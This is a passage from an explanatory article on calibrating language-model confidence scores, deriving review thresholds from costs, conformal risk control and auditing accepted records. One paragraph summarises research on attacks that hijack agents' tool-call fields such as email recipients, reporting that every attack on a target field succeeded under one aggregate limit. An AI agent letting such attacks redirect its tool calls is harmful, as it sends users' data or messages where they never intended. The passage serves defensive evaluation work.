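A company that knows how far its confidence scores are off can correct them without changing the model. The simplest correction, histogram binning, replaces each score with the share of records with that score that were correct. In the earlier example of 200 cost figures, 0.95 becomes 0.80, 0.75 becomes 0.70 and 0.55 becomes 0.50. On these records, the Brier score falls from 0.2005 to 0.186 and the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.11 to zero. AUROC stays at about 0.63 because the ranking of the records doesn't change.

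The company fitted the new scores to these same records, so it needs another labelled sample to test them.

### Formulas for correcting a score

Two common methods fit a smooth curve. Both convert the score to log-odds, logit(*c*) = ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), adjust the result, and convert it back with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number, *T*:

*ĉ* = σ(logit(*c*)/*T*)

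A *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. Platt scaling has a slope *a* and a shift *b*, which a program chooses to fit the labelled outcomes:

*ĉ* = σ(*a* × logit(*c*) + *b*)

A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so a developer has to cap it, for example at 99%, before using either formula.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy should not fall as the score rises:

1. A program sorts the records by score and calculates the share correct at each score.
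2. Where a higher score has a lower share correct than the score below it, the program merges the two groups and uses their joint share.
3. It repeats this until the shares never fall as the score rises.

Isotonic regression gives the same result as binning here because the share of correct records already rises with the score. If 24 of the 30 records scored 0.55 had been correct (80%), their share would have been higher than the 70% for records scored 0.75. Isotonic regression would then have merged the two groups and given all 80 records a score of 0.74.

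| Raw score | Share correct | Temperature scaling (*T* = 2) | Platt scaling (*a* = 0.44, *b* = 0.14) | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Temperature scaling works poorly on models that are usually wrong but always confident, because it cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven small open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the science questions right, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced this error only to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

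The methods need different amounts of data. The documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn advises against isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 labelled examples, because it then tends to fit chance patterns. But *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) reports large improvements with as few as 50 examples. Both can be right, since even a rough correction helps when scores are far too high, as they were in that study. The study also found that harder questions required fewer examples. If only 5% of confident answers are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain about two or three errors, too few to show how overconfident the model is.

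No recalibration method works best on every task. Zhao and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence on general-knowledge questions from 0.176 to 0.021, while histogram binning raised it to 0.232. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that temperature scaling was generally ineffective on code revision, while binning and isotonic regression did about as well as Platt scaling. Platt scaling is a reasonable first choice for a few hundred records, as long as the company compares the corrected scores with the uncorrected ones on records it did not use for fitting.

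A correction is also specific to the model and task it was fitted on. When Ma and colleagues fitted an isotonic correction to a Llama model on hard mathematics problems and applied it to easier ones, the model's ECE rose by 0.189. A correction fitted to a Qwen model raised Llama's ECE on the easier problems by 0.458.

### Why correction does not improve the ranking

A correction that keeps the scores in order leaves AUROC unchanged. Shen proves that a company setting a threshold on the corrected scores can accept only sets of records that it could already accept with some threshold on the raw ones. Isotonic regression can even lose distinctions, because it gives merged groups the same score. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 different confidence levels to about five.

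The company can improve the ranking only by adding information, such as the file type. If it fits separate corrections for digital and scanned filings, digital records with a score of 0.95 keep it, while scans with the same score drop to 0.50.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Once the scores are accurate, the company can derive its threshold for acceptance from two costs. If a figure has a probability *p* of being correct, accepting it without review costs (1 − *p*) × *C*ₑ on average, where *C*ₑ is the cost of an error. A review costs *C*ᵣ. Accepting is cheaper when:

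(1 − *p*) × *C*ₑ < *C*ᵣ, or *p* > 1 − *C*ᵣ/*C*ₑ

If a review costs $4 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. The highest corrected score in the example is 0.80, so every record goes to review.

| Policy for the 200 records | Reviews | Accepted errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | $0 | 54 × $100 = $5,400 | $5,400 |
| Accept those scored 0.95 | 80 × $4 = $320 | 24 × $100 = $2,400 | $2,720 |
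| Review all | 200 × $4 = $800 | $0 | $800 |

The raw scores would have led to the same decision, but only by luck. If a review cost $6, the threshold would be 0.94, and the company would accept all 120 records with a raw score of 0.95. It would save $6 per record on reviews but lose an average of $20 per record to errors.

For the digital filings alone, accepting a record costs $5 on average, slightly more than reviewing it. But with 76 of 80 records correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 98%, so the company should label more of these filings before deciding whether to review them.

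Lin and colleagues trace the rule to a 1970 paper by the engineer C. K. Chow. The form above assumes that reviewers find every error, leave correct values alone and have time for every record sent to them. It also assumes that all errors cost the same. If a wrong figure for a small supplier costs only $20, the threshold for that figure is 0.80.

Real reviewers miss errors, especially if they have got used to approving. If they find only a share *d* of the errors, a review pays for itself only when:

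(1 − *p*) × *d* × *C*ₑ > *C*ᵣ

The threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.92 if reviewers find half the errors, and to 0.60 if they find one in ten. At 0.60, the company would accept most of its records unread, with all their errors. The arithmetic is correct, because such a review wastes $4, but the company would do better to improve the review. It can measure *d* by mixing records with known errors into the queue.

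Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose they find every error in the digital filings but change 1% of the correct figures to wrong ones. A review then prevents $5 of errors and costs $4.95, so it is barely worth doing. Lin and colleagues describe a more general rule that covers both problems by comparing the model's expected loss with the reviewer's expected loss plus the cost of asking.

The timing of an agent's questions also matters. Lin and colleagues point out that two runs can be equally likely to fail even though a simple question would save one and nothing can save the other. An airline's agent that doubts a refund should therefore ask before issuing it, even if it would have better grounds for doubt afterwards.

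### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use a labelled sample to give a company a guarantee rather than just an estimate, without assuming that the scores are calibrated. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one. For a cost figure, the set might contain both $63.1 billion and $71.2 billion. At a 90% level, the set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, but this is an average over labelled samples and future records, not a guarantee for any single record.

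Conformal risk control sets an acceptance threshold instead. The user chooses a risk budget α, and a program finds the lowest threshold *t* for which:

(wrong records accepted at *t* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the next record being wrong. In the company's sample, a threshold of 0.95 gives (24 + 1)/201 = 12.4%, and one of 0.75 gives (39 + 1)/201 = 19.9%. A budget of 15% therefore leads to a threshold of 0.95.

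That 15% budget limits the share of all records that are both accepted and wrong, and a record sent to review counts as harmless. The error rate among accepted records can therefore be higher than 15%, and in the sample it is 20%. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that accepts 10 of 100 answers, two of them wrong. Its error rate is 20% among accepted answers but 2% over all queries.

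Harmful actions can be measured as a share of the actions an agent proposes or of those it carries out, and the two are easy to confuse. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to an agent that operates a phone, and states that a budget of 1% keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent carries out on its own. The formula guarantees only that the harmful actions the agent carries out on its own are at most 1% of all the actions it proposes. If the agent carries out a quarter of its proposed actions, up to 4% of those carried out could be harmful.

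Other methods do limit the error rate among accepted answers, but they need more data. With Shen's method, a company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below a stated limit. For 24 errors in 120 records, that limit is about 27%. To lower it to the 4% that the cost rule requires, the company would need at least 74 accepted records with no errors, or 117 with one. Shen used 200 labelled questions for each of 22 combinations of model and task. The method approved a threshold for three combinations at a 20% error limit and for none at 10%, although Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only about 8% of the science questions.

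Some targets are impossible for any method to meet. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that if a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the limit is α, the system must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them. With μ at 27% and α at 4%, that is 24%, or 48 of the company's 200 records. With a perfect score, the company would reach this minimum by sending 48 of the 54 errors to review. With a weaker score, it would have to send more records. The company can use the formula to check whether a target is realistic before it pays for a larger sample.

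### Averages, changing data and dependent steps

These guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that labelled and future records could be swapped without changing any probabilities. New document types or a new model break this assumption. Shen chose thresholds on science questions to keep errors below 20%, then applied them to questions built around common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points. Kotte moved thresholds between datasets in 16 tests, for instance from news text to social media posts, and 14 exceeded a 10% limit. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not help, because at least 40% of the outputs on the new data were wrong. A stricter monitor stayed within the limit in all 16 tests by withholding output whenever it could not establish that the limit held, but it needed the correct answers for withheld outputs as well as released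 ones.

A low average violation rate can also hide a high rate in one type of field. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on agents that fill in the fields of a tool call, such as the recipient and text of an email. Target fields, such as recipients, made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields could allow violations in about 8% of target fields. In one test with a 10% limit, only 2.9% of all fields were violated, but every attack on a target field succeeded.

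Rahman and colleagues therefore give each kind of field its own threshold. With a 1% budget, violations in target fields stayed at or below 0.3% for all six models, but the detector could read the attacker's text, which a real one could not. The agents also got much less done than they did under most of the single thresholds. Rare fields are also a problem, because a 1% budget needs at least 99 labelled examples of a field, and the tests had at most 22 for login credentials.

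Steps in the same run depend on each other, so their records are not separate evidence. Feng and colleagues therefore keep stretches of a run together when they split their data. Guarantees for single steps also do not carry over to the whole run. If each of twenty steps has a 1% risk, the lowest limit that always holds for the run's risk is 20%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes that adding risks this way is valid however the steps depend on each other, but too cautious when errors tend to occur together.

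A joint guarantee can be less wasteful. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) tested a three-stage pipeline that found names in news text, linked them to a database and classified them. A 90% guarantee for each stage covered all three together in only 86.5% of cases. Splitting the risk equally among the stages raised this to 93.4%, and setting one joint threshold on the worst of the three stage scores raised it to 96.4%. Even then, coverage was 82% on the hardest fifth of the texts and 100% on the rest. At an 80% target, the joint method reached only 76.6%. The scores came from the models' probabilities for their own top answers, so the test shows how guarantees combine, not how often the pipeline was right.

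Results for systems that keep changing are promising, but they cover error limits far looser than a finance database needs. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports no violations in 20 runs at each of three limits, from 20% to 30%, for a medical model that its developers kept updating. The model's error rate was about 28% even with nothing withheld, so the 30% limit was easy to meet. Sun and colleagues passed a separate check at each stage of a three-model system, but their error budget allowed 45% of all queries to end in an accepted error.

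### When to require evidence instead of a score

When a value can be checked against a source, such as a cost figure against a filing, checking it is better than refining its confidence score. Scores are still useful for values with no source to compare, such as forecasts, and for deciding which records a reviewer should see first.

Sánchez argues for a "receipt" for every claim, meaning a link to the document that supports it. One link for a whole report is too coarse, as is one confidence percentage. A receipt identifies the evidence for an answer but doesn't explain why the model gave it. Sánchez did not test whether receipts make answers more accurate. The software that runs the tools, not the model, should record the link, as with the retrieval status.

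| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses | Cost and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code compares the value with the linked passage | Values the source does not contain | Misprints in the source; a figure from the wrong year, unless the code also checks the year | Cheap to run; may reject "$8.4M" where the source has "$8.4 million" |
| Code repeats the calculation | Wrong arithmetic | False inputs and missing rows | Almost free; may reject a value with different rounding |
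| A second, independent source | Misprints, faulty tools and incomplete data | Errors that both sources took from the same place | Another lookup; sources can differ for good reasons, such as restated accounts |
| A person compares the value with the source | Most errors, including misread context | Whatever the person approves by habit | $4 in the example; may spoil correct values |

Suppose a comparison with the filing flags 90% of the wrong figures in the example and 5% of the correct ones. About 56 of the 200 records would go to review, including seven correct ones, at a cost of about $224. Of the 144 records that pass, about five would be wrong, or 3.7%. Accepting those 144 would cost slightly less than reviewing them, a result that no threshold on the confidence score could achieve. But if the comparison caught only 80% of the wrong figures, about 7% of the remaining records would be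 wrong, so they would all need review too. The company therefore has to measure both rates on labelled records, as it would for a confidence score.

Links also make checking cheaper. In Sánchez's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 37 cents per correct answer when it had to search the full folder, and 5.5 cents when the folder held only the relevant documents. A checking agent that starts from a link has a similarly narrow search. Even a full second search, at 37 cents to $1.20 per correct answer across the six models, would cost less than the $4 review. But models share many errors, so a second search should not replace a comparison in code where one is possible.

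*AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives similar advice for agents with a shared memory. It warns against relying on a model's own report of how uncertain it is. It recommends comparing output with a reference text before storing it, and storing the evidence for each entry too. AWS sells the tools it recommends for this, and the guidance includes no test results.

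### Auditing accepted records

After launch, reviewers see only the records that the system withholds, so errors in accepted records can go unnoticed. Every month, the company should compare a random sample of accepted records with their sources. User complaints are no substitute for these audits, because users rarely report a false figure that looks plausible. The audits also provide labels for accepted records, which Kotte's stricter monitor needs in addition to the labels that reviewers already give withheld records.

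Suppose the company expects 4% of its accepted records to be wrong and audits 200 a month. It would find eight errors in an average month. If it investigates whenever it finds 14 or more, it will raise a false alarm in about 3% of months and have about a 94% chance of noticing a rise to 10% in the first month. A rise to 5% could go unnoticed for a long time, so to catch such a small change the company has to audit more records or combine several months. It can also audit fields where errors are expensive more often, as long as it weights the results accordingly.

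When an audit finds a false value, the company has to find the other records affected by the same cause. AWS advises flagging everything the agent stored in the same session and warning the agents that may have read it. It also advises marking false entries as invalid instead of deleting them, so that staff can trace how they spread. This is much easier if every record includes its source link, the raw score and the versions of the model, prompt and correction.

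A new model or prompt invalidates the correction, the threshold and any conformal guarantee. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) similarly argues that the rules in an agent's safety guarantee can stay, but developers have to estimate the probabilities again from new runs. Before it switches, the company can run the old and new versions on the same labelled records, then refit the correction and test it on records it has held back. Until that test is done, the company should send the new version's output to review, whatever the scores. It should also retest the checks against sources, because a new model may write figures in a format that the code rejects.
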